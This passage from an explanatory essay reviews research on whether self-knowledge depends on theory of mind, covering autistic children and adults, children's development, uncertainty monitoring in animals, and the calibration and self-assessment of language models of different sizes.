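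Nicholson and colleagues also point out that their theory-of-mind task may have been harder than the control tasks, because its answer choices were a new pair of words on each trial, while those in the control tasks were always "male" and "female". A fairer control would be an equally demanding task that doesn't involve thinking about minds, such as choosing which word in a new pair on each trial rhymes with the last word of a sentence.

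Even if the interference is specific to theory of mind, it is evidence against only the two-systems theory. Goldman's theory also predicts the interference, because it holds that understanding others draws on self-knowledge. Nicholson and colleagues therefore need the autism result as well to favor the one-system theory over both rivals.

### Autistic adults

That result is less consistent in adults. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) reviewed the earlier studies that asked autistic people how confident they were in their answers. Four of the five studies of children and adolescents found their confidence judgements less accurate than those of comparison groups. Among the studies of adults, some found no difference, one had mixed results and one found a deficit.

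Carpenter and colleagues had people bet on their answers instead of asking how confident they were. They asked 21 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults which of two images had more dots, or which of two lines was longer, and let them bet up to five pence on each answer. The average correlation between betting and being right was almost as high in the autistic group (0.37) as in the non-autistic group (0.44), and a difference that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. The autistic adults took longer to place their bets, 2.09 seconds against 1.83 ($d = 0.66$), although they were no slower at judging the images.

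Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults reached the same accuracy by a slower, more deliberate method, perhaps one learned at school. In the comparison group, people who did better on a film-based test of social understanding placed their bets much faster ($r = -0.73$). This relationship was weak among the autistic adults ($r = -0.19$), as expected if they were using a different method. But with about 20 people in each group, both correlations are very uncertain. The explanation also makes the one-system theory harder to test, because poor accuracy would support the theory and good accuracy could be attributed to compensation. Testing autistic children on the same task would help, since they should do worse than adults if the explanation is right.

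Alternatively, betting may be a poor test of explicit metacognition. A bet on a patch of dots is much like a choice between a triangle and a circle, which autistic participants also did well at. If so, the adults' accurate bets are weak evidence about the one-system theory. Carpenter and colleagues doubt this, because people with better theory of mind placed their bets faster, which suggests that betting involves theory of mind in some way. Nicholson and colleagues describe an earlier study of adults in which autistic participants were as good as others at skipping trials they were likely to get wrong but less accurate when they rated their confidence. This is the same pattern as in the children, so at least some autistic adults have a difficulty that is specific to explicit judgments.

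The theory-of-mind tests are also questionable. In the best known, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person in the photograph is thinking or feeling. Some critics think it measures how well people recognize emotions, which is quite different from understanding that Maxi has a false belief. In the experiment with children, the autistic group scored only slightly lower on this test than the comparison group. They scored much lower on a test in which participants watch two animated triangles and describe what is happening ($d = 1.14$), but that test also requires people to put their interpretation into words.

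Confidence accuracy correlated weakly with the triangles test ($r = 0.24$ in the children and $0.26$ in the students) but not with the eyes test. Both correlations were significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a relationship only in the predicted direction. The children's correlation also pools the autistic and comparison groups. The autistic group scored lower on both measures, which alone would produce some correlation. Other studies have found correlations of about 0.25 with the eyes test. If that is the true size, the two abilities share only about 6% of their variation, and a study would need about 90 participants to detect the relationship reliably.

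### Brain activity

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, looked for separate systems in the brain. They had 34 students learn 30 word pairs and then predict, for each pair, whether they would remember the second word when shown the first. The students made the same predictions about another person, whom they named. Light sensors on the scalp measured changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain.

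When participants made predictions about themselves, they showed more activity in the right fusiform gyrus, which other studies have linked to memory retrieval. When they made predictions about the other person, they showed more activity in several regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, which is often active when people think about others' intentions. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as support for two systems.

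But a student who predicts her own recall can try to remember the word, which doesn't help much in predicting someone else's recall. The one-system theory allows people to use different evidence for the two predictions, so it is compatible with different patterns of brain activity. The sensors also couldn't reach the medial prefrontal cortex, a deeper region involved in judging one's own performance. If both kinds of prediction rely on it, the sensors would have missed this shared activity.

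### Following children over time

The clearest evidence that theory of mind develops before the ability to report one's own knowledge comes from studies of what children know about memory, for example that a long list is harder to remember than a short one. *Knowing minds* (Kloo, Sodian and colleagues, 2020) reports that Lockl and Schneider (2007) found that children with better theory of mind at ages three and four knew more about memory at five, after allowing for language ability. Another study found that theory of mind at about four and a half predicted knowledge about memory half a year later, while early knowledge about memory did not predict later theory of mind.

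There is also some experimental evidence. Training preschoolers in theory of mind improved their knowledge about memory, according to studies cited in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti, 2025). These experiments are stronger evidence of an effect than any correlation.

But a child can know how memory works in general and still misjudge what she herself remembers. Kloo and colleagues came closer to self-reports by using the partial-ignorance task with two toys. They followed 67 German children from the age of two and a half. At the first visit they tested whether the children understood what another person could and couldn't see. They gave them false-belief tasks from the age of four, and the partial-ignorance task at five years and nine months.

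Children who had done better on these earlier tests were more likely to admit partial ignorance, even after the researchers allowed for verbal intelligence and executive function, the ability to control one's attention and impulses. Kloo and colleagues think the tasks share a structure. A child who passes the false-belief task understands that Maxi's picture of the kitchen can differ from the real kitchen. In the partial-ignorance task, she has two pictures of the box in mind, one with each toy, and has to see that either could be true. The researchers compare this to understanding that Peter's mother has a false belief about what Peter believes, which children also grasp at around six.

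The study offers limited evidence about which ability develops first, because the children did the partial-ignorance task only once, at the end. The researchers therefore couldn't check whether an early ability to admit ignorance predicts later theory of mind. They also measured executive function at two and a half, more than three years before the final task, and children's self-control changes a great deal in that time.

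Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2024), in *Thinking about thinking*, found the opposite order. They tested 52 Scottish children on both abilities three times, about six months apart, starting when the children were three or four. To test self-knowledge, they showed the children two heavily pixelated pictures, asked them to point to one, such as the duck, and then asked whether they were "sure" or "not so sure". At the first session, 80% of the children were more often right than wrong when they said they were sure. Only 19% passed the theory-of-mind tests, and only 6% passed these before the certainty test.

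Children who were good at judging their certainty also tended to have better theory of mind later, but inhibitory control, a part of executive function, mediated the relationship. The researchers measured inhibitory control with games such as saying "night" when shown a picture of the sun. This makes sense because a child who knows that the chocolate is in the drawer has to hold back that answer to say where Maxi will look. Symeonidou and colleagues propose that children first become aware of their own mental states and then, once they can set their own perspective aside, learn to reason about other people's.

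This supports a version of Goldman's theory, but the order may partly reflect how hard the tests were. The theory-of-mind score combined several tasks, including some about false beliefs and hidden emotions. At the first session, 67% of children passed the easiest task, which only required them to see that people act on what they believe. The certainty test also may not have measured a lasting difference between children, because scores from the second session had almost no correlation with those from the first or the third ($r = 0.08$ and $0.12$).

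The theory-of-mind tests included questions about the child's own earlier beliefs, like the one about the crayon box. Children learned to answer these at about the same rate as questions about what someone else would think. So children seem to know early on when they are unsure, while their ability to recognize that they were wrong before develops together with their understanding of others. The one-system theory explains the second finding better than Goldman's does.

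Symeonidou and colleagues also report a separate study in which self-monitoring and inhibitory control predicted theory of mind in Scottish children but not in Japanese children. They suggest that Japanese children grow up paying more attention to others and so rely less on their own perspective as a starting point. We would expect this sort of variation if Zawidzki is right about the role of culture, but a single comparison between two countries can't establish that he is.

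### Monitoring without theory of mind

The relationship with theory of mind is absent from some studies of younger children. Leckey and colleagues showed 176 two-year-olds a series of pictures, then showed them pairs of pictures and had them pick the one they had seen before. A year later, 157 of the children did a similar task and also rated their confidence by pointing to one of three images. Children who had looked back and forth more between the paired pictures at age two were better at age three at reporting higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones ($\beta = 0.25$). Their theory of mind at three did not predict this, nor did how often their parents reported them saying "I don't know" at two.

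Leckey and colleagues see this as evidence for separate systems. They suggest that comparing the options gives toddlers practice in telling strong memories from weak ones, even if they are not aware of doing so. However, the three-year-olds were hardly any more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With so little self-monitoring, it would be hard to find anything that predicts it. The coefficient for theory of mind was negative ($\beta = -0.16$), though, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger study would have detected. A link could still develop later, once children monitor themselves more.

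In the button-pressing study by Bernard and colleagues, the children did monitor themselves. They correctly named 71% of the pixelated pictures they had chosen to answer, but only 7% of those they had skipped. Their scores on three false-belief tasks had almost no correlation with how well they used the buttons ($r = 0.08$).

Average false-belief scores rose from 35% at age three to 75% at five, but the three-year-olds used the buttons as well as the five-year-olds did. If skipping the right pictures depended on understanding beliefs, the older children should have been much better at it. Short, noisy tests could explain the low correlation, but noise would not hide such a large difference between the age groups. The study does not rule out simpler forms of theory of mind, which toddlers may have before they can pass a spoken false-belief test.

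### How strong is the dependence?

Procedural metacognition does not seem to depend on theory of mind, at least not the kind that standard tests measure. Children who fail false-belief tasks can still skip pictures they can't recognize, and autistic children can bet on their own answers as well as other children can.

The evidence suggests that explicit reports of one's own knowledge depend modestly on theory of mind, to a degree that varies with the kind of report. The evidence is strongest for general knowledge about memory, where training in theory of mind has improved children's scores. But such knowledge and theory of mind are both about how minds work, so the improvement doesn't show that a child needs theory of mind to notice her own uncertainty. For judgments of confidence, the main evidence is the deficit in autistic children and the small correlations in other groups. The experiment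 in which students did two tasks at once adds less than it first appears to.

Children don't need a full understanding of false belief to say "I don't know." Most of the three-year-olds Meyer and colleagues tested could admit partial ignorance to a partner, though most children of that age fail the standard false-belief task. They may rely on a simpler part of theory of mind, the understanding that someone who hasn't seen inside a box doesn't know what is in it. Children typically have this understanding between the ages of three and four. A richer theory of mind could then matter mainly in harder cases, such as when a plausible answer comes to mind and nobody has asked the child to check it. This would reconcile the results of Meyer and colleagues with those of Kloo and colleagues, but no study has yet tested the same children on both versions of the task.

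## Do animals monitor their own uncertainty without theory of mind?

Animals can't say "I don't know", and few researchers think a monkey or a rat understands false beliefs as a 5-year-old does. If these animals still act on their own uncertainty, that ability needs neither language nor a full theory of mind. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) sorts the experiments by whether an unsure animal can avoid the problem, look for missing information, or bet on its answer.

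### Declining to answer

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published an experiment in which a dolphin named Natua classified tones as high or low. Natua could also give a third response, "uncertain", and he used it mostly for tones near the boundary between high and low. Smith et al. (2019) add that he waggled his head and worked his jaw on some trials. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated this hesitation, and their ratings followed the same curve as his "uncertain" responses.

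When monkeys sort lines by length or circles by size, they make most of their errors near the boundary between categories. They can decline a trial without reward or penalty, and according to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, they decline the trials they are most likely to get wrong.

A monkey that declines trials with medium-sized circles might have learned only that those circles seldom bring food. Declining would then work like a label for "medium". To prevent this, some researchers held back all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the monkey could not connect them with particular circles. Tests on capuchin monkeys also suggest that declining differs from labeling. Capuchins readily learned a response for "intermediate" patterns but rarely used an "uncertain" response, even when errors brought heavy penalties. However, this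 evidence is weakened because the experimenters rewarded the "intermediate" response and not the "uncertain" one, and capuchins seem unusually willing to take risks.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment used memory instead, so that nothing on the screen showed how hard a trial was. A rhesus macaque saw a picture, which then disappeared. On some trials, after a delay but before the memory test appeared, the monkey could choose to take the test or decline it. On other trials it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favorite food, while declining guaranteed a less attractive one.

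*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox that also reviews earlier work, summarizes the results. After longer delays, the monkeys remembered less and declined more often, but when they were free to decline, they stayed accurate even after long delays. A monkey that declined simply because the delay was long would not have been more accurate on the long-delay tests it accepted. It had to pick out the trials on which it still remembered the picture.

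Monkeys can monitor their memory of the order of events, as well as whether a picture is familiar. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they had to report which of two images had appeared earlier in a list, and their decisions to take or decline the test reflected how well they remembered the order.

### Betting on an answer

A monkey that declines a test gives no answer, so researchers can't compare its confidence with its accuracy on that trial. Having the monkey bet after it answers makes this comparison possible. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on perceptual judgments. In a new memory task, the monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, they bet by choosing between two icons.

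The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants* gives the payoffs. The high-risk icon added three tokens to a bank on the screen if the answer was right and removed three if it was wrong. The low-risk icon always added one token, and a monkey that had collected enough tokens got food. If a monkey's answer has probability $p$ of being right, a high-risk bet is worth on average

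$$3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3$$

tokens. This exceeds the one certain token when $p$ is above two-thirds. The monkeys mostly chose high risk after correct answers and low risk after errors, and they did so immediately, without new training for the memory task. In a second experiment, they learned to request hints on problems that they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

### Waiting for a reward

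Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odors and report which was stronger. The choice was harder when the mixture was closer to half and half. Many of the neurons they recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely matched a mathematical model of confidence. The rats could also bet on their choice by waiting for a delayed reward, and they were more willing to wait when the model predicted higher confidence.

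That experiment recorded only whether a rat stayed or gave up. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) measured how long ten rats would wait. After a correct choice, water arrived after an unpredictable delay of half a second to eight seconds. After an error, nothing happened, so the rat had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water after 10–15% of correct choices to see how long rats would wait when they were right.

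Suppose a rat's choice is correct with probability $C$, and the delay before a reward follows an exponential distribution with time constant $\tau$. As time passes without water, it becomes more likely that the choice was wrong. After waiting for a time $t$, the rat can expect reward at the rate

$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{C e^{-t/\tau}}{1 - C + C e^{-t/\tau}}.$$

It should leave when this rate falls below $\kappa$, the rate at which it could earn rewards by starting new trials. Setting the two equal gives the best waiting time:

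$$t^{*} = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right).$$

With the researchers' time constant of 1.5 seconds, a rat that earns one reward every 15 seconds on average should wait about 6.6 seconds if it has a 90% chance of being right, but only 3.9 seconds if it has a 60% chance.

The rats' behavior fit the model well. Their accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. After correct choices, they waited longer when the mixture was easier, but after errors they waited less. In the model, a rat chooses wrongly on an easy mixture only if its impression of the smell falls on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers. Such an impression usually lands close to the boundary, so confidence is low. A rat that had merely learned to wait longer for easy mixtures would have waited just as long after errors.

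Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waiting times were much less related to whether they were right. Choosing an answer and acting on confidence in it therefore depend on partly different brain processes.

### Looking for missing information

Most tests given to great apes need little training. In the tubes task, which Call and Carpenter also gave to toddlers, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look into the tubes more often if they haven't seen where the food went. Subias and colleagues report that when looking takes more effort, apes cut back on it mainly when they already know where the food is, so they aren't simply searching until they spot it. Some also look less if the experimenter shakes the right tube and the food rattles.

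Rhesus macaques look for information even when they have had no chance to learn from rewards. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys made only one decision. Monkeys that had watched a person hide food tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to peer first into a central spot that let them check both hiding places.

Other primates do less well. Capuchins look into transparent tubes, where the food is already visible, and into bent tubes, where looking reveals nothing. The only study of lemurs found no sign that they look more when they need to, although its transparent tubes may have confused them.

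### Responding to risk

If macaques represent their own uncertainty but can't represent what other monkeys know, self-knowledge can exist without theory of mind. That would count against Carruthers's one-system theory, which predicts that animals have self-knowledge only if they can also attribute mental states to others.

Carruthers and Williams (2019) reply in *Comparative Metacognition* that the animals may not be representing their own minds. They explain the animals' choices as first-order judgments of risk, which are about the world rather than the animal's own thoughts. A monkey that estimates a low chance of food will choose the safe option without having to represent its own uncertainty. Likewise, an animal that looks into a tube may be curious because it lacks information, without knowing that it lacks it.

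Nicholson and colleagues explain monkeys' bets in the same way as people's choices in their own gambling task. An easy, or fluent, decision feels good and makes the risky option attractive, while a difficult one has the opposite effect. On this account, the animal bets on its correct answers because these tend to be the easy ones. They argue that if people can do well on such a task without thinking about their own minds, this is at least a "proof of concept" that monkeys do so too. But monkeys might solve the task differently.

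The rats' waiting times are easy to explain in first-order terms. In the model, confidence depends only on how far the perceived odor mixture is from the half-and-half boundary, relative to the noise in perception. The rat needs information about the smell and the likely reward, but no part of the calculation represents a belief as a belief. Kepecs and colleagues emphasize that "relatively simple operations" can produce confidence estimates.

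### Which results are hardest to explain this way?

Many of the controls in animal experiments are meant to rule out a simpler explanation, that animals learn through reward which response to give to which stimulus. Smith, Beran and colleagues, in *Animal Metacognition*, accept that such learning could explain some of the experiments but argue that it explains several important results poorly. One is monkeys' immediate transfer to a new task, before they have had a chance to learn which of the new pictures are risky. Transfer is much less of a problem for Carruthers, because a feeling of ease can accompany a memory as well as a judgment of line length, and a monkey that relies on this feeling can keep using it when the task changes.

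Hampton's test is harder for the fluency account to explain. The monkey chooses whether to take the test before any answers appear on the screen, so it can't yet feel how easily it picks one. It also can't be declining merely because none of the answers attracts it, a common alternative explanation when the test and the option to decline appear together. The monkey must be using something left over from seeing the picture, presumably the strength of its memory.

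This result is stronger in some species than in others. In similar experiments, only one orangutan and one gorilla declined appropriately when they had to choose before the memory test. Macaques judge their memory less accurately before the test appears than when they can see it, which suggests that they normally use the test pictures as a cue as well as their memory.

Response speed, the most obvious sign of an easy decision, poses another difficulty for the fluency account. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which monkeys' confidence judgments did not depend on how fast they had responded. The monkeys began to use speed as a cue only when the researchers disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* found that rats' waiting time reflected their confidence much more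 faithfully than their reaction time did. A decision might still feel easy without being fast, but researchers would then need another way to measure ease in order to test the account.

The evidence from misleading cues is mixed. In one study, rhesus macaques bet more on their memory of high-contrast pictures, even though they remembered them no better than low-contrast ones. Subias and colleagues treat this as evidence of metacognition, because people make similar mistakes. The result fits the fluency account at least as well, since a high-contrast picture is easier to process.

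Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, looked for the same kind of mistake in 13 capuchins and five macaques that had passed the training. The monkeys remembered small or similar-looking images less well, but they did not bet less on them. Most preferred the same bet whatever the image. This does little to settle the dispute, because their bets depended neither on how easy the images were nor on how well they remembered them. The safe bet was also less safe than in Kornell and colleagues' experiment, because a wrong answer still meant no food and a ten-second wait.

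All of these results are consistent with the broader claim that animals respond to risk. A weak memory could directly lower a monkey's expectation of food without the monkey representing the memory as weak. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex could damage that expectation just as it could damage a representation of confidence. Almost any successful bet would fit this claim, so it is hard to refute with more betting experiments.

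The disagreement is also partly about what counts as metacognition. Hampton (2019) argues that some of the monkeys' choices rely on introspection of private mental states, such as memories. Nelson and Narens count a process as monitoring if it takes in information about a memory and uses it to control behavior. Carruthers also requires the animal to represent the memory or the uncertainty *as* a state of its own mind, so a monkey could meet Hampton's standard without meeting Carruthers's.

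### What animals understand about other minds

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, and researchers still disagree about how much theory of mind animals have. Low-ranking chimpanzees take account of what a dominant rival has seen when they compete for food. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans scenes in which a person had a false belief about where something was. The apes tended to look toward the place where the person would wrongly search. This suggests that apes track beliefs, but they might instead just expect a person to search for something where that person last saw it.

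Given a choice, rhesus macaques will steal a grape from a person who can't see it rather than from one who can. Laurie Santos's group at Yale also found that macaques looked longer, as if surprised, when a person who had seen where a piece of fruit went reached into the wrong box. If the fruit had moved without the person seeing it, the monkeys looked equally long wherever the person reached. The group concluded that monkeys represent what others know, but not what they falsely believe. A later Japanese eye-tracking experiment found that macaques did look toward where a person with a false belief would search. Others doubt even that monkeys represent what others know. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes wrote in 2015 that there was no consensus that any animal attributes any mental state.

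So macaques are a less clear case of self-monitoring without theory of mind. If they understand that a person who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it, they may have the same simple understanding of ignorance that 3-year-olds could be using when they tell a partner they don't know something. Under the one-system theory, macaques could then represent their own ignorance too. Rats are a clearer case because nobody has comparable evidence that they understand false beliefs, but their waiting is also the easiest behavior to explain in first-order terms.

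### What a successful bet can show

Hampton proposed four criteria for metacognition in animals, which Subias and colleagues say researchers generally accept. The animal must do something that can be scored for accuracy, and its accuracy must vary. It must also have a second behavior that regulates the first, such as skipping a trial, and this behavior must improve its results. An animal can meet all four criteria without any concept of knowledge. Meeting them shows that some internal signal tracks the animal's chance of being right and guides its behavior, which is enough for procedural metacognition. Passing such a test doesn't by itself show explicit metacognition, in an animal or a language model.

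Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues that suggests where people and other apes begin to differ. Chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, each holding a reward, and then saw the rewards through lenses that could make the smaller one look larger. When this view contradicted their choice, chimpanzees and 5-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before deciding, but 3-year-olds did not. In another version, a partner looked inside and pointed to the other box. Children of both ages tended to check again, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Even the 3-year-olds, then, took someone else's opinion as a reason to doubt their own. This fits Frith's idea that explicit metacognition serves cooperation, although a chimpanzee might ignore its partner because chimpanzees rarely rely on one another's pointing.

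## Do larger models know better what they do not know?

The animals that bet well on their own answers needed only an internal signal that tracked their chance of being right. In a language model, an obvious candidate is the probability it gives to every token it might output. Larger models predict text better than smaller ones, so their probabilities might also be a better guide to which of their answers are correct.

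### Why text prediction should produce calibration

Kalai and colleagues' argument that training makes a model's probabilities match outcomes covers only one dividing line between likely and unlikely outputs. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a more general argument. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If something is true 60% of the time and a model gives it probability $q$, the average loss is

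$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $q = 0.6$. Lowering the confidence on all of those questions would therefore reduce the loss. Training is a search for improvements of this sort, so a well-trained model should have few easy ones left.

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, the model's confidence in it is that token's probability. But a model asked for the capital of France might output "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and no single token's probability is its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across all questions with 70% confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

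They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction such as changing 70% to 60% would lower its loss. They then assume, with partial proofs, that training finds any such correction that is easy for the model to learn. To make the correction, the model has to adjust its first token according to how likely the finished answer is to mean Paris. It therefore needs information about its own probable answers before it produces any of them, but it doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

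The theory also predicts where calibration fails. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimize this loss, so it may disrupt calibration. Step-by-step reasoning may disrupt it too, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard math problem from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the math problems. It made base models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

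None of this gives a reason to expect larger models to be better calibrated, and the tests found no improvement with size. Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Developers seldom publish how much data and computing power they used, so the researchers also used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Among base models answering directly, accuracy had no correlation with calibration error.

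What a larger model gains is information. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each word its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated. It is also nearly useless. For a calibrated model with prediction $q_X$ in context $X$, the average loss on the next token $Y$ splits into two parts:

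$$L = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X).$$

The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is uncertainty that no predictor could remove. The mutual information $I(Y; X \mid q_X)$ is information about the next token that the context contains but the model does not use, and this part shrinks as models grow. Recalibrating 45 pretrained models reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, so there was almost no calibration error left for scale to remove. Using more of the information in the context can still improve discrimination without changing calibration.

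A calibrated probability also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from chance, whereas a person who says "I don't know" often means that they lack the knowledge. A model may give 50% to each of two continuations because it is predicting a coin toss or because it never learned the fact. Comparing separately trained models can help to tell these cases apart, because they should agree about the coin but may disagree about the fact. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, as models get larger, this disagreement shrinks more slowly than the errors the models share. Comparing models therefore reveals a growing share of what they have failed to learn, but no single model can perform this check on itself.

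### Longer texts

These results on calibration concern single tokens and short answers. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied whole passages. They call a model $\hat p$ entropy calibrated if its average loss on text it generates equals its average loss on human text from the distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(Y)\right].$$

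The left side measures how uncertain the model is as it writes, and the right side measures how uncertain it should be, judging by its errors on real text. For base models, the two sides start out nearly equal and then drift apart. Eventually a model generates an odd word, which becomes part of the context for the next one, and the uncertainty per token keeps rising, unlike in human writing.

Cao and colleagues measured this error in four families of models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. On stories and encyclopedia articles, the error roughly followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 0 in the older families and −0.13 in the newer ones. At −0.13, cutting the error to a tenth would take a model about 50 million times larger. On computer code, the newer families' exponent was −0.35, so the same cut would take a model only about 700 times larger.

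They explain the slow progress with a simplified model that makes an error whenever it generates a word it saw only once in training. If the frequency of words falls with their rank $i$ as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a word after training on $m$ words shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance falls slowly. More text repeats some of the words that had appeared only once, but it also adds new ones, much as a larger collection of biographies would still contain many birthdays that appear only once. The predicted exponents were close to the measured ones, but with only three datasets this could be partly luck.

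Post-training lowers a model's entropy, which helps chatbots write long, coherent answers. It does not solve the problem, because the largest post-trained models now have too little entropy and their loss on human text is higher.

### P(True) and P(IK)

The claim that self-knowledge improves with scale goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Its authors, at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared four pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects.

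The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration dropped sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can pick the most plausible of several presidents by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to reject every name on the list. Children who have seen two toys make a similar error when they pick one of them instead of saying they don't know.

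For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when judging one of its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated. Twenty examples largely fixed the calibration. Showing the model four more of its own attempts at the same question also helped, particularly when the answers were short.

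P(True) improved with size on most tasks. Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it rated more likely true than false, and the difference grew as models got larger. Larger models were thus better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, even though their answers were also harder to judge. But P(True) is a judgment about the world. The model has to estimate whether Thomas Jefferson was the third president, and it would face the same question if somebody else had suggested Jefferson. The researchers note that their models had no way to tell their own answers from other people's.

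P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes closer to self-knowledge because the model is given only the question. For each of many trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share. Larger models learned this task better, but because it is an added training objective, the result doesn't show what scaling achieves alone. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for separating questions it usually answered correctly from the rest.

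| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short computer programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The models' ability to predict whether they knew an answer carried over partly from trivia to unfamiliar tasks, and more so in larger models. The probabilities they gave on new tasks were often far off, usually too low, but they changed sensibly with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%.

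P(IK) might still measure only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. So each model had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences of 5 to 7 percentage points were small.

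*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also reports training each of two models, A and B, to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. Model B predicted its own results better than model A predicted them (AUROC 0.87 against 0.85), but the two predicted A's results equally well. P(IK) therefore seems to depend mostly on the question rather than on which model is answering.

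### Confidence in words

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with pretrained models and read their confidence from probabilities, but someone using a chatbot sees only what it writes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Every model, whatever its size, had a median confidence between 80 and 100 on both sets of questions.

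Within each family, larger models were more accurate and had lower calibration error. Calibration error could fall this way without any growth in self-knowledge, even if the models gave every answer the same confidence. If a model attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, its confidence is 40 percentage points too high. If a larger version also attaches 90% to every answer but gets 85% right, the gap is only 5 points. Calibration error has fallen to an eighth of its earlier value, but the stated confidence is identical and the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, come close to this pattern.

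| Parameters | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Misconceptions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

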